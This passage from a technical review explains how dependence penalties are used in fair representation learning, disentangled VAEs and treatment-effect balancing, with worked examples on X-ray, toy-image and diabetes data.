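The shared form that Makar and colleagues identified was already familiar in fairness research, which used penalties long before 2022. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) described a "regularization strategy" in earlier work, including a 2011 method by Kamishima and colleagues that added a mutual-information penalty to logistic regression. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) organised most of the recent work it covered around minimising a loss while limiting the dependence between V and the forecast, either unconditionally or given the true value.

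The five methods below differ in what they constrain and in whether they condition on the label:

| Method | What it constrains | Given | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned fair representations (2013) | Representation | Nothing | Gaps between group averages |
| Variational fair autoencoder (2015) | Representation | Nothing | MMD |
| Adversarially fair representations (2018) | Representation | Nothing or Y | Adversary |
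| Adversarial debiasing (2018) | Prediction | Nothing or Y | Adversary |
| Fair empirical risk minimisation (2018) | Average loss | Y | Limit on the gap between groups |

Zemel and colleagues represent each person by the probabilities of belonging to a set of clusters. Their objective sums a prediction loss, a penalty on the gaps between the two groups' average probabilities, and a reconstruction loss that keeps other information about the person. Because their classifier is linear in these probabilities, equal averages give the groups equal average predictions.

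Equal averages are not enough for other classifiers, because the groups' probabilities can still differ in spread, as in the earlier covariance example. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) pointed out this weakness. On the Adult census data, a non-linear classifier recovered the protected attribute from the earlier method's representation. The leak disappears if a user of the representation receives only one cluster per person, drawn at random from that person's probabilities, because the draw has the same distribution in both groups.

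Louizos and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few random variables and reconstructs the input from them. The reconstruction step also receives V, so the compressed representation need not contain it. But if Y and V are associated, information about V can still enter through the label, and an MMD penalty between the groups' representations reduces this leakage. The penalty is not conditioned on Y, so when Y and V are associated it also penalises information about Y.

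The method suits nuisance attributes better. In photographs of 38 people's faces under five lighting directions, it reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising the lighting from 96% to 57%, and raised accuracy at recognising the person from 78% to 85%.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives the adversary the representation for demographic parity, and the representation plus the label Y for equalised odds. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) traces this line of work to a 2016 model by Edwards and Storkey. Madras and colleagues changed the adversary's score to average within each group, or within each combination of group and label, so that the largest group doesn't dominate it.

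Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary only the prediction, again adding Y for equalised odds. On Adult, the resulting model came within about 1% of equalised odds. One of their simulations shows why deleting V from the inputs is not enough. The model received V and a measurement u that was on average one unit higher when V = 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave u and V weights of 0.7 each. Training for demographic parity gave them weights of 0.6 and −0.6, so the prediction depended on u − V, which has the same distribution in both groups. The model had to use V to remove u's dependence on V from its output.

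Adversarial debiasing has the same aim as the shared form, but its training procedure doesn't match exactly. Each step works against the adversary and also removes the part of the prediction gradient that would help the adversary, so the step is not simply the gradient of a loss plus a penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that training reaches the desired independence if it converges and the adversary is strong enough, but they acknowledge that most neural networks don't satisfy the proof's convexity assumptions.

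Donini and colleagues limit the difference in risk between groups instead of adding a penalty. Their fair empirical risk minimisation, as *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) describes it, minimises the loss while keeping the conditional risks approximately equal across groups. If the loss counts errors, the conditional risk among ill patients is the share the model misses. Equalised odds then holds if the groups have equal risks among the ill and equal risks among the healthy. With other losses, the groups' average losses can match while the predictions still depend on V. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives a more general version, which can constrain the distribution of either the predictions or the errors. In convex problems, a limit and a suitably weighted penalty lead to the same solution, but this need not hold for neural networks.

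The shared form in the first section also includes the assumption that the finished model needs only X, but three methods need V as well for every new person. The encoder of the variational fair autoencoder takes V as an input, as did the encoder in Madras and colleagues' experiments. The full version of Zemel and colleagues' method measures distances differently for each group.

### Which guarantees carry over to new classifiers and new labels

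Zemel and colleagues envisioned an impartial party building the representation and vendors training their own classifiers on it. If φ(X) ⊥ V holds exactly, every classifier that takes only φ(X) as input satisfies demographic parity, whatever label it is trained to predict. This is because any function of φ(X) is then also independent of V.

Madras and colleagues extend the guarantee to representations that are only approximately independent. Suppose a vendor's classifier flags 50% of women and 20% of men, a gap of 0.3. An adversary could guess "woman" for everyone the classifier flags and "man" for everyone else. Its score is the share of women it identifies plus the share of men it identifies, minus one, which is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3. The best possible adversary scores at least this much, so its score is an upper limit on the parity gap of every yes-or-no classifier built on the representation.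 An adversary that is still worse than the best possible one after training gives no such limit. Elazar and Goldberg used attackers to show how easily training produces such an adversary.

A similar limit holds for equalised odds, but only for the label that the adversary received. Suppose a representation contains only the correct pneumonia diagnosis, so it satisfies equalised odds for pneumonia, and a vendor uses it to predict who needs oxygen. Regardless of sex, 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others need oxygen. The most accurate classifier that uses this representation flags everyone with pneumonia and no one else. Among the patients who need oxygen, it flags 162 of 169 women (96%) but only 18 of 81 men (22%), because most of the men who need oxygen don't have pneumonia.

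Madras and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on health insurance records. They trained a representation for equalised odds between patients above and below 70, using a measure of mortality risk as the label, and then trained ordinary classifiers on it to predict ten medical conditions. The representation gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten. But the equalised-odds gap, the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates, ranged from 0.019 to 0.439. Training with an adversary that received only predictions gave similar results to training with an ordinary fairness penalty, and neither produced reliably fair representations for the new labels.

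Training for one criterion also does not ensure that a model meets another. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that the method of Madras and colleagues had a parity gap of 0.029 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.244 when trained for parity. When trained for equalised odds, it had a parity gap of 0.125 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.074.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often combine several penalties. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) trains a network to produce one representation for disease and another for age, sex and ethnicity. Within each minibatch, the method subtracts the average for ill patients from each ill patient's representations, and likewise for healthy patients, then penalises the remaining covariance between the two representations. This class-centred decorrelation is a linear penalty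 for equalised odds, because subtracting the averages removes differences that come from the diagnosis.

Sun and colleagues add a distance-correlation penalty, which compares the distances between patients in one representation with those in the other. They compute it over the whole minibatch, with ill and healthy patients together, so it also penalises dependence that comes from the diagnosis. If each representation were a single 0-or-1 number, one for disease and one for sex, a perfect diagnosis on the skewed X-ray table would have a decorrelation penalty of 0 but a distance-correlation penalty of 0.60, out of a maximum of 1.

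On 34,809 test images from CheXpert, the full method reduced the average equalised-odds gap from 15.41% to 10.86%, while the AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients, fell only from 83.80% to 83.36%. The two penalties do not account for the whole reduction in the gap, because it was 14.28% without the part of the method that pulls together the representations of similar patients with the same diagnosis. A new classifier could still identify sex from the disease representation with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training.

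Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) chose demographic parity for *FairNVT* because they considered penalties that condition on the label more complex and potentially less stable to train. *FairNVT* adds small trainable modules to a frozen image model to produce a task representation and a sensitive one, and adds random noise to the sensitive one. An HSIC penalty reduces the dependence between the task representation and V. Because the classifier receives both representations, a low HSIC does not guarantee parity in its predictions. A separate penalty targets the parity gap directly.

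Training a model on a representation independent of V does not guarantee fairness by criteria such as equalised odds or sufficiency, although *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that it does. The rule that flags 30% of each sex violates both criteria, even though its output is independent of sex. The paper's method, which combines two kinds of data such as MRI and PET scans, also requires only zero covariance with V. As the covariance example showed, this doesn't guarantee even demographic parity.

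### Fairness without a dependence penalty

Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to reach equalised odds without changing training. They take a trained classifier and choose the probability of flagging a person for each combination of group and original prediction. These probabilities are chosen to minimise errors while equalising the error rates across groups. If the classifier produces scores, they choose a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation where necessary.

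The rule above that flags 90% of ill patients, and is right about 90% of the patients it flags, makes 60 errors per 1,000 patients. But it flags 39% of healthy women and 0.5% of healthy men. One equalised-odds adjustment of its yes-or-no answers leaves the women's results unchanged, keeps each man's flag with a probability of 96%, and flags 38% of the cleared men at random. Both sexes then have the same error rates, but the rule makes 300 errors per 1,000 patients, as many as if it declared everyone healthy. No other such adjustment makes fewer errors.

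Adjusting scores can work much better. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of Y given all the inputs, including V, their adjustment produces the best possible equalised-odds classifier. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) confirms that adjustment after training can always attain equalised odds in binary classification, though a useless constant classifier also attains it. Unlike a penalised model that uses only X, the adjusted classifier needs V for each new person, and the adjustment does not change the representation.

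Current software still offers both approaches. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation, covers adversarial debiasing as implemented in the Fairlearn library, and error-parity, a tool that works on any model that outputs scores.

Another idea of fairness is that similar people should be treated similarly. Dwork and colleagues formalised it by requiring two people's predictions to differ little whenever the people are close under some measure of similarity. The condition applies to pairs of individuals and need not mention V, so it isn't a dependence penalty. If the measure were based on the state of people's lungs, the condition would forbid the parity rule's treatment of ill women and healthy men. Zemel and colleagues point out that someone must supply a suitable measure of similarity, which is the hardest part of the approach. They also wanted their own method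 to treat similar people alike, and checked this after training by comparing each person's prediction with those of the nearest neighbours.

Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which also concerns individuals and requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had V been different. The X-ray table does not contain enough information to check this. Demographic parity, equalised odds and sufficiency depend only on the joint distribution of f(X), Y and V, and Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with the same joint distribution can differ in how the variables affect one another and in what seems fair. Counterfactual fairness therefore needs a causal model, and its relation to the group criteria depends on that model.

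A method for counterfactual fairness can still contain a dependence penalty. In some experiments, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses an autoencoder to summarise each person in a single number, with an MMD penalty to make that number independent of V. If the penalty reaches zero, the number has the same distribution in every group, but this alone does not show that any one person's prediction would stay the same if V changed.

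## What do disentanglement methods penalise, and why do they need labels?

*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) defines a disentangled representation as one where a change in a single number corresponds to a change in a single factor, such as an object's position or the direction of the light. An attribute V would be easy to remove from such a representation by deleting the number that corresponds to V and keeping the rest.

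Most methods try to learn this structure from unlabelled images by penalising dependence among the numbers in the representation. Their training objective is a loss plus a penalty, but the loss doesn't involve a label Y and the penalty doesn't involve V. These methods fit the shared objective only once someone supplies labels that tie part of the representation to V.

### Three parts of one penalty

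The usual starting point is again the variational autoencoder (VAE), with an encoder from images x to random latent variables z and a decoder back to images. Training maximises the average over images of

log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for one image, q(z | x), is from a fixed prior p(z) in which the latent variables are independent.

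Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, prove that the average of this KL term over the training images is a sum of three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole dataset. The first part is the mutual information between the image and the latent variables. The second, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the latent variables are independent of one another. The third measures how far each latent variable's distribution is from its prior.

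A toy example shows how the parts differ. Suppose the data consist of four equally common images, showing a square or a circle on the left or the right. The model has two latent variables, each 0 or 1, and the prior treats them as two fair coin flips. Call an image a "match" if it shows a square on the left or a circle on the right. Three possible encoders then have these values, in bits:

| What the two latent variables record | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
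|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, position | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape, shape again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape, match | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The KL term is 2 bits for all three, so an ordinary VAE can distinguish them only by how well they reconstruct the image. The methods below change the weights on the three parts:

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
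| β-VAE (β > 1) | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE (γ > 0) | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE (β > 1) | 1 | β | 1 |

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the whole KL term by β. This also penalises storing information about the image, so reconstructions get worse as β rises. Kim and Mnih proposed FactorVAE to avoid this cost by adding weight only to the total correlation. Chen and colleagues independently proposed β-TCVAE, which has the same objective when β = 1 + γ.

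FactorVAE and β-TCVAE estimate the total correlation differently. FactorVAE trains a discriminator to distinguish real latent vectors from ones made by shuffling each latent variable separately across a minibatch. β-TCVAE computes a biased estimate from the minibatch and needs no second network. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) still starts from the total correlation penalty.

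A low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that an encoder that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. Requiring good reconstruction rules out that encoder, but not the third encoder in the example. Its two latent variables, shape and match, are independent, and together they determine the position, so the decoder can reconstruct every image perfectly. Yet changing the shape while keeping the position fixed changes both variables.

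### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the ambiguity in the toy example arises whenever there are two or more true factors and they are independent continuous variables.

The simplest case has two factors, z₁ and z₂, that are independent standard Gaussians. Define two new variables:

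u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Both u₁ and u₂ have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₁ minus half the variance of z₂, which is zero, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A decoder that first recovers z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂ produces the same images. But u₁ and u₂ each mix both factors, and we can't tell from the images which pair is the real one. Other mixing angles work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

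For factors that aren't Gaussian, the proof converts each one to a Gaussian by matching percentiles, mixes them as above, and converts the mixtures back. The new variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but each one depends on all of those factors.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data and models, so a particular network may still find the right factors because its architecture happens to favour them. Locatello and colleagues tested how often this occurs. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods on seven sets of images, mostly simple synthetic ones, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored each model's disentanglement against the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

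Chen and colleagues had already seen some of this variability. β-TCVAE had the highest median score in their comparison, but about half of its runs could still perform poorly. A user without labels cannot tell which runs those are. In the larger study, measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models. Settings chosen with labels from one dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset with a new seed, but only 59.3% of the time on another dataset.

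Another problem is that most of the methods penalise dependence in random samples from the encoder, whereas users normally take the encoder's mean as the representation. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means. One of the six methods, DIP-VAE-I, was an exception because it penalises covariance in the means directly.

### Tying a block to the attribute

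Labels for V let a method specify which latent variable should encode it. In *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) assign one latent variable to each protected attribute and leave the remaining variables as a free block. They add two terms to the VAE objective. One rewards each assigned variable for predicting its attribute, and the other penalises the total correlation among the assigned variables and the free block. Variables within the free block may depend on one another because they don't need to be removed individually.

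This penalty fits the shared form, with reconstruction as the main loss and the assigned variables standing in for V. Its target is demographic parity. A user who needs parity by sex deletes the variable for sex, and one who needs parity by sex and age together deletes both. The encoder needs the attributes only during training. Using an assigned variable in place of V works fully only if the variable captures V completely. If it predicts sex correctly for 90% of patients, the free block can be independent of it and still contain information about the sex of the other 10%.

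Creager and colleagues tested the method on images of simple shapes, after skewing the data so that shape and horizontal position were correlated. They deleted the latent variable for shape and trained a new classifier to predict the position. The parity gap almost disappeared with little loss of accuracy, while β-VAE and FactorVAE reduced it by at most about 0.05. Even these unsupervised baselines needed labels, because someone had to find the latent variable most correlated with shape before deleting it. On more than 200,000 real photographs of celebrities, however, neither the new method nor β-VAE was better for every combination of attributes.

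Hwa and colleagues used a block of the representation in the same way in an image generator, but made the penalty conditional on the label Y. When they made the whole high-level representation independent of skin type given Y, the generated images became blurred and unrealistic. They therefore applied the penalty to only part of that representation and trained the rest to predict skin type. This also let them change skin type in a generated image while keeping other characteristics.

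Some methods that their developers call unsupervised still use these labels. In *FairDRL-ST*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2025) say their system for predicting demand for services such as shared bicycles does not rely on demographic group labels. But its discriminator compares the true sensitive attribute with a generated version, so training requires data on that attribute.

### Are disentangled representations fairer?

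Even if V is unrecorded, a disentangled representation might make it easy for a later classifier to ignore V. To test this, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, reused the 12,600 trained models. For every possible pair of factors in each model, they trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled examples, with one factor as the label and the other as the protected attribute. This gave more than 90,000 classifiers. They measured unfairness as the average distance between the distribution of predictions for all images and the distribution for images with a given value of the attribute, so zero means demographic parity.

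Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, even though the label and the attribute were independent in all the data. This is possible because a classifier's errors can depend on the attribute. For example, if small objects are hard to recognise, even the best possible classifier may guess the most common shape more often for small objects than for large ones. Its predictions then depend on size, although shape is independent of size.

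More disentangled representations, as measured by five of the six disentanglement scores, generally gave fairer predictions. They also gave more accurate predictions, which could explain why they were fairer. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each representation with the five closest to it in accuracy. The association between disentanglement and fairness weakened but mostly remained, with exceptions on two datasets. The most accurate classifier in a group was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

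This last result depends on the label and attribute being independent. When they are, a classifier that makes no errors satisfies parity, so more accurate classifiers tend to come closer to parity. In the skewed X-ray data, even a perfect diagnosis violates parity, so choosing the most accurate model would not be a way to find one that satisfies parity.

### When the factors are correlated

Real factors are often correlated, as foot length and height are in people. Penalising total correlation is then a mistake even if the model is otherwise ideal. In the toy example, suppose squares appear on the left 90% of the time and circles on the right 90% of the time, with both shapes still equally common. The two encoders that allow perfect reconstruction now have these values:

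| What the two latent variables record | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-dimension KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, position | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Shape, match | 1.47 | 0 | 0.53 |

The total is still 2 bits for each encoder, so the VAE and β-VAE objectives score them equally. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on the total correlation, so their objectives give a better score to the entangled encoder, which mixes the factors.

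With continuous factors, the bias exists even in an ordinary VAE. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the prior treats the latent variables as independent but the true factors are correlated, the model can match the data exactly only by entangling the factors. For example, because height and foot size are correlated, a disentangled model would generate tall people with small feet too often.

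They then trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated one pair of factors. In one dataset of three-dimensional scenes, the pair was an object's size and the viewing angle. The entanglement score for this pair was 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation increased, while the median for other pairs stayed at 0.08–0.09. In the best of the 180 models trained on the strongest correlation, one latent variable followed the trend of size and angle rising together, and another recorded deviations from it. This is the continuous version of recording shape and match. Unfairness also rose with the correlation when one factor of the pair was the label and the other was the protected attribute.

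Chen and colleagues had reported that β-TCVAE could find the right factors in mildly correlated data, where the most common combination of factors was only four times as likely as the rarest. Träuble and colleagues also found that weakly correlated factors usually remained separate.

A few labels can greatly reduce entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression that predicts the two factors from the two entangled latent variables, then replaced those variables with the predictions. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Using more labels made little further difference. A linear correction suits ordered factors such as size, but it can fail for categories such as colour.

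Full labels do not save a penalty that demands unconditional independence. Suppose one block of the representation determines shape and another determines position. If the blocks were independent, shape and position would have to be independent too, since each can be computed from its own block. When the factors are correlated, at least one block must therefore lose information about its factor. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove this and propose penalising dependence between the blocks conditional on each factor in turn:

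I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) + I(z₁; z₂ | s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the labelled factors, and z₁ and z₂ are their blocks. On the skewed toy data, this penalty is zero for the encoder that records shape and position. It is 0.47 bits for the encoder that records shape and match, because shape and match determine each other once the position is known.

The penalty is closely related to equalised odds. If s₁ is the diagnosis Y, s₂ is the patient's sex V, and the second block records sex exactly, then the first term is zero if and only if z₁ ⊥ V | Y. The second term is always zero because the second block is constant among patients of one sex. Unlike total correlation, this penalty fits the shared objective, because it is used with a prediction loss and a named attribute.

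Funke and colleagues compared the alternatives on a problem they could solve exactly, where a linear model recovers two factors from noisy measurements. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training and are uncorrelated at test time. The table gives the share of the factors' variance that each model explains:

| Penalty | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Unconditional | 69.8% | 65.0% |
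| Conditional | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a penalty, the model uses each measurement to correct noise in the other, which helps only while the factors stay correlated. The unconditional penalty forces the predictions to be uncorrelated even though the factors are correlated. The conditional penalty removes the model's reliance on the correlation but lowers training accuracy by one percentage point.

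On celebrity photographs in which most men smiled and most women did not, a network without a penalty failed on 49% of the rare images of unsmiling men. The conditional penalty reduced this to 25%. Funke and colleagues estimate the penalty by shuffling blocks among examples with the same attribute value, much as Hwa and colleagues later did. The method therefore works only for attributes with discrete values, and it needs more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies a conditional penalty to agents that learn from images, and reports better performance when the correlations between image features change.

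Roth and colleagues (2022) proposed a different relaxation, factorised support. Any value of one latent variable must be able to occur with any value of the others, but the combinations need not be as frequent as independence would imply. Foot length and height could then stay correlated, as long as every pairing of the two can occur. The condition can also detect some cases in which the latent variables mix the underlying factors. If the values of two factors fill a square, rotating them by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which extreme values of both variables cannot occur together. The condition cannot detect a rotation of two Gaussian factors, because their values cover the whole plane before and after it.

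### Learning from pairs of images

Pairs of images can replace labels if the images in each pair share most of their factors. Neighbouring video frames are a natural source of such pairs, because little changes between them. In the rotated-Gaussian example, suppose two images differ only in z₁. The correct representation then changes in one latent variable, but the rotated one changes in both u₁ and u₂. A method that favours representations in which few variables change can therefore rule out the rotation, which it could not do with unpaired images.

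Locatello and colleagues used this idea in Ada-GVAE, a 2020 method. For each pair, it compares the encoder's two outputs one latent variable at a time and treats the variables that differ least as shared. It then replaces the two distributions for each shared variable with an average, so both images must be reconstructed from the same values. Locatello and colleagues also proved that pairs are enough to identify the factors when the number of changed factors is known, even if nobody records which ones changed. Their analysis assumed that the factors are independent.

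Träuble and colleagues tested the method on correlated data, using pairs that differed in one factor. They preserved the correlation within the pairs, so when size changed, for example, it usually changed only slightly. The models were still much better disentangled than the unsupervised ones, and often had a perfect score at every strength of correlation. Unfairness between the correlated factors fell sharply, occasionally to zero.

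Training on pairs separates the factors but doesn't show which latent variable represents V, so removing V still requires some labelled examples. Pairs are also hard to obtain for many protected attributes. A camera can record the same object from two angles, but Träuble and colleagues note that it may be impossible to change a person's sex or race while leaving everything else the same.

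## What do treatment-effect methods penalise when they balance treated and untreated groups?

In treatment-effect estimation, V is a choice that could have been different, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, rather than a trait such as the patient's sex. Researchers want to know how much that choice changed the outcome. Balancing methods learn a representation φ(X) whose distribution is similar among treated and untreated patients, then use it to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.

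### One patient, two possible outcomes

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, give the example of a patient with diabetes. X contains lab results and demographic facts, V is 1 for a new drug and 0 for the standard one, and Y is the patient's blood sugar afterwards. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y₁, the blood sugar on the new drug, and Y₀, the blood sugar on the standard drug. The data only ever show one of them. The individual treatment effect is

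τ(x) = average of Y₁ − Y₀ among patients with X = x

Many researchers now call τ(x) the conditional average treatment effect, because two patients with identical records may still respond differently. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) uses this term.

Suppose X records only whether the diabetes is mild or severe, blood sugar depends only on severity and the drug, and doctors give the new drug mostly to severe cases:

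| | Patients on new drug | Patients on standard drug | Y₁ | Y₀ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 450 | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Severe | 450 | 50 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The new drug lowers blood sugar in every patient, by 1.5 on average, but it seems to raise it by 1.3 because average blood sugar is 9.7 on the new drug and 8.4 on the standard drug.

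Comparing patients of equal severity gives the right answer. In general, comparing patients with the same record X works under strong ignorability, which has two conditions. The first, (Y₀, Y₁) ⊥ V | X, means that among these patients, the choice of drug is unrelated to how they would do on either drug. It fails if doctors act on something that X omits, such as a patient's diet, and we cannot detect this from the data. The second, overlap, means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each drug.

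### Counterfactual regression

If X contains hundreds of lab results, few patients match exactly, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Shalit and colleagues' counterfactual regression (CFR) uses a shared network to compute φ(X), which it passes to two output networks, or heads. Head h₁ predicts blood sugar on the new drug and h₀ predicts it on the standard drug. Each patient's outcome trains only the head for the drug the patient took, but both groups train φ. The estimated effect is h₁(φ(x)) − h₀(φ(x)).

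An earlier design fed φ(X) and the treatment V into a single output network. If φ(X) is a long list of numbers, V is only one more input and can end up having little effect on the output. Separate heads prevent this.

The heads still have a problem. In the diabetes data, h₁ learns mostly from severe cases but must also predict for mild ones. CFR therefore minimises

weighted average of ℓ(h_V(φ(X)), Y) + λ × complexity of the heads + α × distance between the groups' φ(X)

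The weights make each treatment group count for half of the loss. The distance is either MMD or the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is also the largest gap between two averages of the same function, here over functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Shalit and colleagues call the version with α = 0 TARNet.

### The error bound and the experiments

For squared loss, they prove that

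error in the effects ≤ 2 × (L₀ + L₁ + B × distance − 2σ²)

The left side is the average squared difference between estimated and true effects. L₀ and L₁, which can be estimated from the data, are the errors of the two heads on their own groups.

The distance term accounts for errors the data cannot show, such as h₁'s error on patients who took the standard drug. h₁ has an expected loss at each value of φ, and the average of that loss differs between the two groups only because their distributions of φ differ. This difference is therefore at most B times the largest difference in averages for any function in the chosen class, where B scales the loss to fit the class. The σ² term reflects random variation in the outcomes, which is part of L₀ and L₁ but does not make the estimated effects wrong.

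B also compensates for changes in the scale of φ(X). Dividing every number in φ(X) by 100 would reduce the distance without making the groups any more alike, but it would also increase B. In practice B is usually impossible to compute, so α absorbs it and the training procedure fixes the scale of φ(X) instead.

Shalit and colleagues tested CFR on two benchmarks. IHDP has records of 747 children, 139 of whom received specialist home visits. The records come from a randomised trial, but Hill removed a biased subset of the treated children in 2011 to create an imbalance, and simulated the outcomes so that the true effects are known. Jobs combines a randomised study of job training with non-randomised data. Its true individual effects are unknown, so the measure is policy risk, the loss from letting the model decide who gets training. On new cases, the results were:

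| Method | IHDP, individual effects (root mean squared error) | IHDP, average effect (absolute error) | Jobs, policy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| TARNet (no penalty) | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CFR with MMD | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| CFR with Wasserstein | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Most of the improvement over linear regression came from the network itself. The penalty reduced the error in individual effects by a further fifth on IHDP, but made little difference to the average effect or to policy risk on Jobs. Shalit and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped less on Jobs because they could evaluate policies only on its randomised part, where the groups were already alike. The MMD penalty used a linear kernel, which compares only means, and did almost as well as the Wasserstein penalty, so the gain on IHDP apparently didn't require matching the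 full distributions.

### Why this is not a fairness penalty

With the treatment as V, CFR's penalty has the same target as the variational fair autoencoder's, a representation φ(X) that is independent of V. This is demographic parity applied to the representation.

But CFR then uses V to make predictions, because each treatment has its own head. A lender who built a fair representation and then applied different formulas to men and women would defeat the purpose of the representation. In CFR, the difference between the two formulas is what we want to estimate. CFR therefore fits the shared objective only if we let f depend on V as well as X. Independence also matters only as a way to estimate effects accurately, so if the estimates are accurate, it does not matter that φ(X) still reveals who took which drug.

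Penalising dependence on the treatment can matter when X itself contains the treatment. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates how the skin tone of the person in an Instagram photograph (V) affects the number of likes (Y). It uses double machine learning, which predicts both V and Y from control variables and then relates the errors in the two predictions. A standard image network encodes skin tone along with confounders such as lighting, so the controls already contain V and leave too little unexplained variation in it to estimate its effect reliably.

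Forcing the controls to be fully independent of skin tone would also remove information about any lighting that correlates with it. Liu and colleagues instead try to remove only the dependence that remains after conditioning on the true confounders. Because the confounders are not recorded separately, they create a deepfake copy of each photograph with a different skin tone and train the network so that the difference between the two representations cannot be used to tell which is which. In simulations, this reduced the error by 73–97%. On 232,089 real posts, it changed the estimated effect of darker skin from −1,455 likes to −522, with a p-value of 0.062.

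### What perfect balance discards

CFR's bound assumes that φ is one-to-one, so X can be recovered from φ(X). Conditioning on φ(X) is then the same as conditioning on X, and ignorability carries over. But a one-to-one map cannot make two different distributions equal, because reversing it would turn equal distributions of φ(X) into equal distributions of X. If treated and untreated patients have different distributions of X, and the penalty uses a distance that detects every difference, it can therefore reach zero only if φ discards information.

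In the diabetes example, severity is the only information. A representation that ignores it has a distance of zero between the treated and untreated groups, and the heads then predict the group averages, 9.7 and 8.4. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 1.44. If the bound applied, it would limit the error in the effects to 2 × (0.81 + 1.44) = 4.5. The actual error is 8.09, because the model estimates an effect of +1.3 for everyone when the true effects are −1 and −2.

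*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that the training objective may not reveal such a failure. The paper studies domain adaptation, where a model learns from labelled data in a source domain and predicts labels in a target domain. Estimating the outcomes of treatments not given is mathematically the same problem under ignorability.

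In one example, each input has two coordinates, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source data and the same sign in the target data, but each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains. A representation that keeps only one coordinate, whichever it is, therefore has zero penalty and zero error on the source data. On the target data, the representation that keeps the first coordinate gives the wrong label every time, while the one that keeps the second is always right.

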